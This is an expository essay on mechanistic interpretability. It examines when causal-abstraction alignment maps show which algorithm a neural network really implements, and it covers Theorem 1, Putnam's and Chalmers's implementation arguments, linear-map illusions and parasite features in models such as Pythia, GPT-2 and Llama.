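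A stands for the first name in the text and B for the second. In the example, the names appear in the order A, B, B and the answer is A, so the full pattern is ABBA. If Juana were giving instead, the pattern would be ABAB and the answer would be Kristi. The ABAB-ABBA algorithm has a single variable, which is true if the text follows the ABAB pattern. The algorithm outputs B if the variable is true and A if it is false.

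An interchange intervention copies only the pattern from the source sentence, not the names. If the base is the sentence about Kristi giving away the mango and the source is an ABAB sentence about two other people, the algorithm switches its answer from Juana to Kristi.

The networks were four models from Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. They have 31 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers intervened at a middle layer, which was the third in the two smallest models, the sixth in the 160M model and the twelfth in the 410M model. They assigned half of the hidden state's coordinates to the variable, gave the RevNet a hidden size of 64 and trained each map with two passes over a million swaps.

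Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task, but with the nonlinear map, untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The fully trained 160M and 410M models also aligned with the algorithm. The trained 31M and 70M models did too, but less well than their untrained versions. With an orthogonal map, the 410M model came close to a perfect score only after full training.

The small models score higher on IIA with random weights than after training, which should not happen if IIA measures how far a network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models saturate late in training, a known problem in which performance stops improving or gets worse. Their hidden states then become highly anisotropic, pointing in similar directions whatever the text is, so the RevNet has more trouble telling texts apart. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the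 theorem's account of where the alignment comes from. On that account, the score depends on how easily φ can read the input from the hidden state, and random weights may preserve the input in a form that is easier to read than poorly trained weights do.

The perfect scores on untrained models came from test sentences that were new but contained names that also appeared in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained 410M model.

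For the two smallest models, training the maps converged only with 64-bit arithmetic and a higher learning rate. For the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat from step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. At the stated batch size of 256, the whole run lasts about 7,800 steps, so a researcher who stopped at step 6,000 would have reported that no alignment existed.

The researchers had a similar problem when they repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410M model. The nonlinear map aligned perfectly in most runs, but in one where the model had learned the task, they found no good alignment. They attribute this to poor training of φ rather than to the model, since they had not tuned the training settings extensively because of the compute required. A low IIA from a nonlinear map is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm, because training may have failed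 to find a good map.

### The algorithm that copies the first object

One algorithm, "identity of first argument", whose variable is a copy of x1, stayed at around 50% with every map (identity, orthogonal and RevNet) on the trained equality network. This appears to contradict the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the cause.

They first considered whether the RevNet had found a map that worked on its training swaps but failed to generalise. However, it scored no more than 55% even on those 1,280,000 swaps. When they cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them. The RevNet could evidently memorise a small set of answers but not a large one, so they concluded that it probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof.

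The network had not discarded x1, since the researchers' search for two inputs with the same hidden state found none. But the first layer moved some hidden states much closer together. The task depends on whether x1 equals x2, not on which object x1 is. Inputs that agree on both equalities were at least 0.085 apart before the first layer, by the researchers' estimate, and as little as 0.0006 apart after it. A map must magnify these tiny differences to recover x1, but not to recover an equality. The researchers found some alignment with this algorithm during the first half of training, mostly in the third layer, but it faded in the second half.

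The first-argument algorithm also uses a different kind of variable from the others. All the successful alignments involved variables with two values, such as whether two objects match or whether a sentence follows the ABAB pattern. The variable x1 consists of four real numbers, and after a swap φ has to make the network respond to whether those numbers equal the base's x2. The experiments therefore show that gradient descent can fit several plausible algorithms with binary variables to networks that do not run them, but nobody has shown that it can do so for every algorithm the theorem covers.

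## The older argument that any physical system implements any computation

Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about when a physical object, such as a brain or a laptop, carries out a particular computation. This problem has the same form as Theorem 1. A natural answer is that the object does so if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the physical changes match the computation's transitions. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that this condition rules out almost nothing, because every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite set of states and a rule for which state follows which.

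Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right kind of program. If a rock runs every program, a functionalist has to accept that the rock has a mind.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument using Putnam's own example, an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and so goes through the sequence ABABABA over seven steps. Suppose we watch a rock for seven minutes. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. Let s1 be the set of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. We label the rock "A" whenever its state belongs to s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" whenever it belongs to s2, s4 or s6. Under these labels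 the rock goes through ABABABA, and under different labels it would go through the sequence of any other automaton of this kind.

John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in 1990. He said that the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation, and he concluded that a computation exists only relative to an observer.

In both the rock argument and Theorem 1, the computation comes from the mapping, and the object provides little more than a series of distinct states. The network's distinct hidden states correspond to the rock's distinct moments, and φ corresponds to the labels.

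### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that a mapping must also hold for transitions that would have occurred in other circumstances. Putnam's labels match only one run of the automaton, because they cover only the states that the rock passed through in those seven minutes. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, it might have entered a state with no label. The automaton may also have a rule, such as "C leads to D", that this run never uses, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

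Chalmers then showed that this requirement alone is easy to meet. Suppose the object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position begins a new series of states, which we can label as a run of the automaton starting from any state not yet used. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input, including the transitions that never occur.

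Automata with inputs are harder to match, because the object must produce the right outputs for its inputs. Putnam conceded this but claimed that it is enough. Consider a machine that outputs zero for every number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. The two have the same inputs and outputs, but the first seems to lack the steps of the second. Chalmers showed that the first can be made to implement those steps by adding only a dial and an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Each state then corresponds to one history of inputs, so we can label it with the state the prime tester would have reached after that history. Chalmers found this result counterintuitive but accepted that it follows.

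This version is very close to Theorem 1. An injective network has an input memory at every layer, and it produces the right outputs because the theorem assumes that it solves the task. Putnam concluded that functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, because having a certain internal organisation would amount to behaving in a certain way. Similarly, if φ is unrestricted, such a network only has to solve the task to count as implementing a particular algorithm.

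Chalmers solved this by requiring more structure. He described a computation's state as a list of components, each with its own value, and required each component to have its own region of the physical system. The rules for how the components affect one another must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that no run produces. Very few physical systems meet these requirements for a complex computation.

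Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to transitions that never happen. He defended only the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the states of a single run of a computation. One can doubt that events which never happen affect what a system experiences, so the dispute matters for consciousness. It matters less for neural networks, because researchers carry out the interventions and observe the results.

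### Why the theorem survives this reply

Causal abstraction seems to include both of Chalmers's requirements. Interchange interventions test combinations that no input produces, and each high-level variable has its own coordinates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would block arguments like Putnam's. It also asks whether stronger versions of these arguments can arise, and Theorem 1 is one.

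The first requirement does not stop it because a suitable φ makes every swap give the algorithm's output, so the relevant counterfactuals are true.

The second requirement does not stop it because the coordinates of φ(h) need not be separate parts of the network. Chalmers insisted on separate regions because otherwise each component's value could be an arbitrary function of the object's whole state. Any object that implemented the automaton without components would then also implement the version with them, so the extra structure would add no constraint. An unrestricted φ allows such functions, and in the proof every coordinate of the code depends on the entire hidden state.

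Applied to a network, Chalmers's rule amounts to the privileged bases hypothesis, so it would reject the two-neuron network in which a 20-degree rotation separates the variables. Chalmers noticed a similar problem in ordinary computers. With virtual memory, a value can move between physical locations while the program runs, so the component that holds it has no fixed region. He thought a weaker condition might be enough, but left open how far one could weaken it before it allowed false implementations again.

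Chalmers also found a false implementation that satisfies his rule. Suppose an object has three components, and at each step every component stores a copy of all three previous values and the latest input. Any one component is then enough to identify everything that came before, just as any one coordinate is enough to identify the whole input in the proof of Theorem 1. Chalmers pointed out that no realistic object could work this way, because the storage would triple at every step, growing by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ over 100 steps. Theorem 1 avoids this growth because it assumes each coordinate is an exact real number, which can hold unlimited information.

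### Natural maps and maps that do no computing

Some critics replied to Putnam that his labels are unnatural, because the physical states he labels "A" have nothing in common except the label. Chalmers did not rely on this reply because he doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule out such labels. He thought the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

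Interpretability researchers can accept a less absolute standard because they need a useful description of a network, not a criterion for minds. They could agree to prefer simple maps, but would still need a reason to expect those maps to identify what the network uses. Sutter and colleagues note that in the 410M Pythia model, IIA follows the model's own accuracy during training more closely with an orthogonal map than with a nonlinear one. They say this might lead one to favor the linear representation hypothesis, but they acknowledge that they cannot formally justify the inference.

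Another reply is that a mapping should only translate between descriptions, and the object itself should do the computing. Chalmers considered two conditions of this sort to exclude his false implementation. The first requires a uniform causal mechanism to underlie each transition, instead of a long list of unrelated cases. The second requires each state to be causally relevant to what the object does. He did not work out either in detail, and he saw a difficulty with the second. It would exclude a prime tester that always outputs zero, which really does calculate even though the results don't affect its output.

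For alignment maps, this reply correctly excludes the lookup table in the proof, where φ⁻¹ performs the algorithm's last step, but it is less clear what else it excludes. Even a rotation computes weighted sums of activations, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes obtained an IIA above the network's own accuracy with an orthogonal map. They take this as a sign that a linear map may also "learn the task". Banning computation by the map therefore requires measuring how much a map computes and setting a limit.

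### Several algorithms or all of them

Chalmers accepted that one object can implement several computations. A computer can run two programs at once, and one program can run by means of another. He saw a problem only if every object implemented every computation, because we would then learn nothing about an object from knowing that it implements a particular computation.

Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that possibility for a computer running two sufficiently advanced AI programs, but Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the view that computation is sufficient for a mind.

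Multiple implementations are common in neural networks even without a flexible φ. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that the paper could list its possible explanations, which it did in two ways.

First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values match the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

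Second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for sets of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. These mappings assigned ranges of activation in particular neurons to the values "true" and "false", so they were far more constrained than the map in Theorem 1.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates.

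They could not list all the explanations of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these 3,209 circuits, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least that many.

However, a network can fit several explanations without fitting all of them. For another XOR network of the original size, the same researchers tested all 56 XOR formulas they could build with up to three levels of gates. Only four had a perfect mapping. The test could not identify a single algorithm, but it ruled out 52, whereas all 56 would pass under Theorem 1.

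The complaint that every algorithm fits and the complaint that more than one fits call for different remedies, though people often treat them as the same. Restricting φ can make some algorithms fail, which answers the first complaint. It doesn't necessarily answer the second, since several algorithms still fitted when the maps could only assign variables to neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably answer it either, because Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single one out.

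Several explanations of a network may work equally well for predicting or controlling its behaviour, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But a researcher who wants to know which steps the network takes needs to choose between the explanations, unless they turn out to describe the same steps.

### When two interpretations are the same

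Counting the competing explanations in the XOR experiments exaggerates how much they disagree, because some are nearly identical. Of the four formulas that passed, one combines "A or B" with "not both A and B", and another uses "both A and B" and "neither A nor B". The search mapped these two formulas to the same neurons, and the variables in the second are the negations of those in the first, so the formulas differ only in which value counts as true. A third formula computes XOR and then combines the answer with "A or B", which never changes the answer.

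Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general definition under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every network, so the method estimates equivalence by comparing two networks without first working out which algorithm either one runs. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task, then measures how often a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The distance depends on how well a linear transformation can turn one set of states into the other. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if the variant and the other network are each closer half the time.

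To test the method on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva designed six that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count to detect duplicates. They built a transformer for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of it. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with one another but only 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms, so the scores also show that some algorithms are more alike than others.

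They then compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. But using the method requires knowing which parts of a model belong to the circuit, and it compares hidden states only through linear transformations, so it already assumes an answer to part of the dilemma.

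The definition also depends on which maps are allowed. If φ is unrestricted, Theorem 1 implies that every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for the task it solves. All algorithms for a task then have the same implementations among these networks, so they count as equivalent, and sorting a list becomes the same interpretation as counting its duplicates.

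## Allowing only linear maps

Requiring φ to be linear is the simplest way to block the lookup table, and most experiments already used linear maps before anyone proved Theorem 1. Sutter and colleagues note that their result does not hold for linear maps. The restriction can allow only rotations, which preserve all lengths and angles, or any invertible linear map, which may also stretch and shear the space.

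### The case for linear maps

Networks read their hidden states through linear maps. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components read by normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the normalisation is linear apart from a rescaling, and that trained models rescale different inputs by very similar amounts. A component can therefore pick out a variable that lies on a straight line in its first step, but would need further nonlinear processing to use one that lies on a curve.

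This is a reason to expect linear storage but not a guarantee. Networks apply nonlinear functions after the matrix multiplication, and Sutter and colleagues report the objection that there is no prior reason to expect such systems to store everything linearly.

Linear methods also have a good record. Researchers have used them to read concepts from hidden states, erase them, and split activations into directions with recognisable meanings. Many variables evidently lie in linear subspaces, but a linear method's successes are little evidence about the variables it missed.

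A linear map cannot carry out most algorithms by itself, which is the argument most important to the dilemma. A swap under any linear φ, as under an orthogonal map, changes the base by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base.

No linear map can reach a perfect score on the two-neuron XOR network from the proof of Theorem 1, where the lookup table scored 16/16. The network's first neuron gives the answer, and its second holds a, which nothing downstream uses. The algorithm under test is y = v XOR b, with v = a. Take the base (0, 1), whose hidden state is (1, −1), and the source (1, 0), whose hidden state is (1, 1). The states differ by (0, 2), and swapping in the source's v must change the answer from 1 to 0. For the base (0, 0), at (−1, −1), and the source (1, 1), at (−1, 1), the difference is also (0, 2), but the swap must change the answer from 0 to 1. Because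 the differences are equal, a linear map adds the same vector to both bases, and no single vector can both lower the first neuron from 1 to below zero and raise it from −1 to above zero.

The earlier experiments are consistent with this. With rotations, some algorithms scored near chance, and scores tracked the 410M Pythia model's own accuracy more closely than they did with nonlinear maps. A high score is therefore harder to get with a linear map and is better evidence that the network implements the algorithm. But a linear map can still produce a match that misrepresents the network.

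### A dormant direction joined to an irrelevant one

Makelov and colleagues examined swaps along a single direction v, a vector of length 1. Such a swap replaces the base's position along v with the source's:

h′ = h(b) + (v · h(s) − v · h(b)) v

The swap can change the output only if base and source differ along v and movement along v affects the output. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

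A causally disconnected direction may separate the inputs, but moving the state along it never affects the output. Moving the state along a dormant direction can affect the output, but natural states barely vary along it. Swapping along either direction alone therefore has no effect on the output. If v points halfway between the two, a swap along v also moves the state along the dormant direction, because the inputs differ along the disconnected one, and this can change the output.

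Their toy network turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input. Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces the correct output, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third neuron is unchanged.

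They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues had already traced how this model uses the order of the names. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, write the order into the residual stream in layers 7 and 8. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 then read it and copy the right name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the two groups. It has 3,072 neurons and contributes little to the task. Its output matrix compresses their activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activation space have no effect on anything later.

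Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the swap made the model prefer the wrong name, as intended.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
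| Only its part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction keeps its effect in both comparisons. It is also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So the same linear method found both a direction that the model uses and one that it apparently does not.

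Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. The result also held for 100-dimensional subspaces. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The random weights had not been trained, so this direction cannot reflect something the layer had learned.

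They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two communicating components. The residual stream carries the variable past the MLP, so the MLP's activations will usually separate the inputs, even within the dimensions that its output matrix discards. Some other direction can usually produce the required change in the matrix's output, and DAS only has to combine the two directions. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers found MLP directions that changed the facts the model recalled, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These directions also failed the two comparisons.

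### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions are ordinary features of distributed representations, not illusions. Inputs make hidden states vary in many directions, which can include directions that the next matrix maps to zero. A faithful representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, so removing that part is a poor test.

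They support this with the toy network's third neuron, whose direction, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping along the full direction gives 5, but swapping along this part gives only 1.8, 20% of the way from 1 to 5, so the test seems to reject the faithful direction.

The 20% depends on whether the shorter vector is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in the toy network the rescaled swap gives exactly 5 and keeps the whole effect. A different form of the objection remains, because with rescaling the illusory direction also keeps its whole effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice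 as much as the faithful one, so neither version of the test singles out the faithful direction in this network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are somewhat artificial in their toy network, because rotating its three activations can make the illusory direction play the role of the faithful one. They also consider whether GPT-2's MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name order and whose effects cancel out, so that a swap along one of them would stop the cancellation. They find this unlikely, since strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare and the same directions appear in a random MLP. Their preferred reading also assumes that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units, and a rotation across both would ignore the boundary between them.

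Wu and colleagues also object that the swaps in the MLP changed at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right. They regard 4% as a failure to find any structure, because in their own study of Alpaca, a language model, IIA was around 85% even on inputs unlike the training data. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that one component among several can matter even if swapping it alone does not change the answer, and that swapping three such components together would change it. This is a fair defence of their measure. But a researcher who requires a high IIA would not have claimed that this MLP direction represents the name order, so the experiment does not show that a high score can be misleading.

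The comparison with the whole MLP is also less decisive than it looks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) observes that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful also has a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so a swap along one direction can exceed a full replacement without being illusory. The random MLP is still the strongest evidence for their view because it does not depend on dividing the direction into parts.

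### Parasite features

A false match would be a more serious challenge if it scored highly where researchers normally look for variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) reports such matches in the residual stream and introduces them with a thought experiment. An English language model predicts "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine subjects, but has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one. But a linear φ can have a coordinate at 45 degrees to both the new neuron and the direction that controls verb number. Copying this coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then pushes the model towards "are", as though the model computed verb number from gender.

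They call such a match a parasite feature. It joins two vectors of length 1, a discriminative direction d, which separates the inputs by the variable, and a steering direction s, which controls the output. For some threshold δd, the position d · h is above δd whenever the variable is true and below −δd whenever it is false. For some threshold δs, the network gives the algorithm's output for a true variable when s · h is above δs, and its output for a false variable when s · h is below −δs.

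The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described requires a disconnected direction and a dormant one. A parasite feature requires only two causally unrelated directions. The network may use the discriminative direction for another task, and it may regularly use the steering direction on other inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusion as a special case of a parasite feature.

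Their definition leaves "causally unrelated" informal. They suggest that directions should generally qualify if they concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and number, or if they do not interact in the network's computation. A researcher has to judge whether either condition holds, which is easy for gender and number but much harder for a plausible step of arithmetic.

### When a linear map can join the directions

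For a variable with one coordinate, every invertible linear map gives a swap of the form

h′ = h(b) + (r · (h(s) − h(b))) w

The map φ reads the difference between source and base along r and writes it along w. The only constraint linking r and w is r · w = 1, so φ can read along the discriminative direction d and write along a mixture of d and s. Let κ be the distance the state moves along s for each unit of difference along d. If d and s are not parallel, κ can take any value, depending on the mixture.

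For a perfect score, κ must be large enough to change the output when the base and source have different values of the variable. In that case, the base and source are more than 2δd apart along d. If M is the largest absolute position of any natural state along s, moving any such state by M + δs takes it past the required threshold.

κ must also be small enough to leave the output alone when base and source have the same value. Their largest difference along d is the spread. The gap is the smallest distance along s between any natural state and a steering threshold. A movement shorter than the gap crosses no threshold. A suitable κ therefore exists whenever

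gap / spread > (M + δs) / (2δd)

If this gap-to-spread condition holds, there is an invertible linear map under which the network appears to implement the algorithm. None of the conditions requires the network to use d when it sets its position along s.

The proof also relies on the network giving the algorithm's output before any swap, and on that output staying the same as long as the state crosses no threshold.

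Rotations can also find parasite features, but under stricter conditions. A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify the difference. In the proof by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, this direction lies halfway between the discriminative direction d and the steering direction s. The swap moves the state along s by half the sum of the differences along d and s. The proof requires that δd exceed M + δs and that the spreads along d and s add up to less than twice the gap. The printed version subtracts s from d where their definition of steering requires adding it, but correcting the sign repairs the argument.

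### A false match in two dimensions

As a made-up example, take a small network that adds two-digit numbers and has a layer with two coordinates, d and z. The coordinate d is positive when adding the ones digits carries a one, and negative otherwise. Later layers don't use d. The coordinate z is zero on every natural input, but later layers would add 10 to the answer if z were above 1 and subtract 10 if it were below −1. The rest of the network computes the sum without using d or z.

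| Input | Carry | State (d, z) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | yes | (1.1, 0) | 91 |
| 35 + 48 | yes | (0.9, 0) | 83 |
| 18 + 11 | no | (−0.9, 0) | 29 |
| 42 + 36 | no | (−1.1, 0) | 78 |

Let the alignment map be φ(d, z) = (d, z − d), with the first coordinate as the block for the carry. This map is linear, and its inverse adds the first coordinate back to the second.

When the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, the base's code is (1.1, −1.1). The swap changes the code to (−0.9, −1.1), and the inverse map turns this into the state (−0.9, −2). The swap changes d but keeps z − d fixed, so z changes too. Because z is now below −1, the network subtracts 10 and outputs 81, as the algorithm does when it adds 27 and 64 without carrying the one.

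In the other direction, the base 18 + 11 with the source 35 + 48 gives the state (0.9, 1.8), and the network outputs 39, as the algorithm does when it adds a carried one. If both inputs carry, as with 27 + 64 and 35 + 48, z moves only to −0.2 and the answer stays at 91. The network matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs, so IIA is 100% even though the network never uses this coordinate.

Here the gap is 1, the spread is 0.2, and inputs with different carries are at least 1.8 apart. Any κ between about 0.56 and 5 works, and this φ has κ = 1. A rotation doesn't work because it moves z by at most half the difference in d, which is only 0.9 when the inputs are 1.8 apart, and the threshold for z is 1. If the threshold were 0.5, a 45-degree rotation would also score 100%.

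### Gender and verb number in language models

To test real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state, applies an invertible 2-by-2 matrix to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The swap then replaces the first coordinate. For comparison, they trained plain rotations with one coordinate for the variable.

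The gender experiment used Pythia-1B, which handles English agreement well. The algorithm breaks English grammar by giving masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, so "The man next to the counter" should be followed by "is" and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". The researchers trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences, intervened at the last token of the subject and tested on 50 new pairs.

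Pythia-1B correctly uses a singular verb for both subjects, so it does not solve this task and the theorem does not strictly apply. When the base and source are the same sentence about a woman, the verb stays singular under every φ. Many verbs can continue each sentence grammatically, so the researchers measured how much a swap shifted the log-odds between singular and plural verbs instead of counting correct answers. The map with the 2-by-2 matrix produced strong shifts across the layers, peaking in layer 4. Plain rotations had some effect, but less consistently.

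The method worked in more than one model. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best shift was 2.83 with the 2-by-2 matrix and 2.03 with a plain rotation. A shift of 2.83 multiplies the relative odds of the intended verb by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation did slightly better than the matrix, 2.53 against 2.46. The researchers leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite feature, but it is hard to see what else the rotation could have found, since the model has no reason to derive verb number from gender.

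### The carried one in addition

The gender experiment shows that a linear map can falsely match a model to an implausible algorithm. The addition experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. It adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and uses that record to compute the tens digit. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. A published benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that the model uses this carry variable, but searches using rotations had failed to find it.

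Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their maps at the last token of the prompt, on 34,400 pairs of sums. The 2-by-2 matrix was enough to align the carry variable, most successfully in layer 20. Without further checks, a researcher might have concluded that the model stores the carry and that rotations were slightly too restrictive to reveal it.

To check this, they took many points in the plane formed by the first two coordinates, moved a randomly chosen prompt's state to each point, and recorded how the answer changed. The prompts formed two clusters, one for sums that carry and one for sums that do not. Both clusters lay in a region where the answer did not change, so moving a prompt's state from one to the other had no effect. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the state moved far enough at right angles to the line joining the clusters. The swap had worked by moving states diagonally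 across both directions, as in the two-dimensional example. The gender task showed the same pattern.

As a comparison with a real variable, the same kind of map was trained on ordinary number agreement, in which "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". This gave a shift of 4.3 in layer 2 of Pythia-1B. The singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs could also steer the output. The map can therefore find real variables as well as parasite features, and the plane distinguishes them even when both scores are high.

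A further test supports the diagnosis for addition. The researchers trained maps under which swapping the carry changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. No sensible method of addition does this, yet every version reached at least 96.6% accuracy. The success of the version with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the carry in this form.

They then removed the plane the map found from the hidden state. The model's accuracy on sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The model can evidently add almost as well without this plane. The researchers warn that language models can compensate for a removed component, so a small drop does not prove that the model normally ignores the plane. The drop was also larger than the variation between random planes, which suggests that the plane may play a minor role. They could not run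 a similar test for gender and verb number because the model does not perform that task.

In a fourth task, the model judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the judgement, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On sentences with new nouns and adjectives, swaps between topics made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other label. Swaps within a topic also shifted the judgement, because the training had rewarded such shifts, so this task is not an example of a clean abstraction. It is still further evidence that the map can steer sentiment from an irrelevant topic.

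### What linearity rules out

Together, the XOR network and the parasite features show the limit of linear maps. An unrestricted φ can choose a separate state for every pair of base and source, whereas a linear φ with one coordinate can only measure the difference between base and source along one direction and add a multiple of one vector. It can fake a binary variable if some direction separates the inputs and a shift along another direction has the right effect on every base. This fails in the XOR network, where the same shift would have to change the answer in opposite ways for different bases.

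Linearity therefore prevents the map from performing the rest of the algorithm's computation, which is a substantial improvement over Theorem 1. But an intervention still only has to move the activations to a point from which the later layers produce the right answer. Restricting the map to a rotation makes this harder because the map must read and write along the same direction, but that direction can still lie halfway between two unrelated ones.

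The restriction can also cause a search to miss real variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that a parasitic match for the carry does not show that Llama lacks a carry variable, because the model might store it nonlinearly. In that case, a linear search could return a false variable instead of the real one.

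## Variables that trained networks store nonlinearly

How limiting it is to allow only linear maps depends on whether trained networks store variables in forms that no linear map can isolate. Researchers have found a clear case of this in small recurrent networks. In language models, they have found many variables with curved representations, but a linear map may still be able to isolate such variables.

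### Circles that a linear map can isolate

Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose the circle lies in a plane of the hidden state, with day number k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The day is a nonlinear function of these two coordinates, because it depends on the angle. But φ only has to give the variable its own block, without computing the day, and a rotation can do this by assigning two coordinates to the plane. Replacing the base's two coordinates with the source's then moves the base to the source's point on the circle.

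A block of one coordinate would fail. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97), copying only the first coordinate from Wednesday into Monday gives (−0.22, 0), which is inside the circle and doesn't represent any day. A researcher who tried only one coordinate might wrongly conclude that the model stores the day nonlinearly.

Circular features are therefore evidence against the claim that every variable has a single direction, but not against the claim that each has a linear subspace. A linear map fails to separate two variables when they share the same directions. Suppose a network stores one variable in the angle of a point in a plane and another in its distance from the origin. Swapping the whole plane replaces both variables, and swapping any line in the plane disturbs both.

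### A memory that works by magnitude

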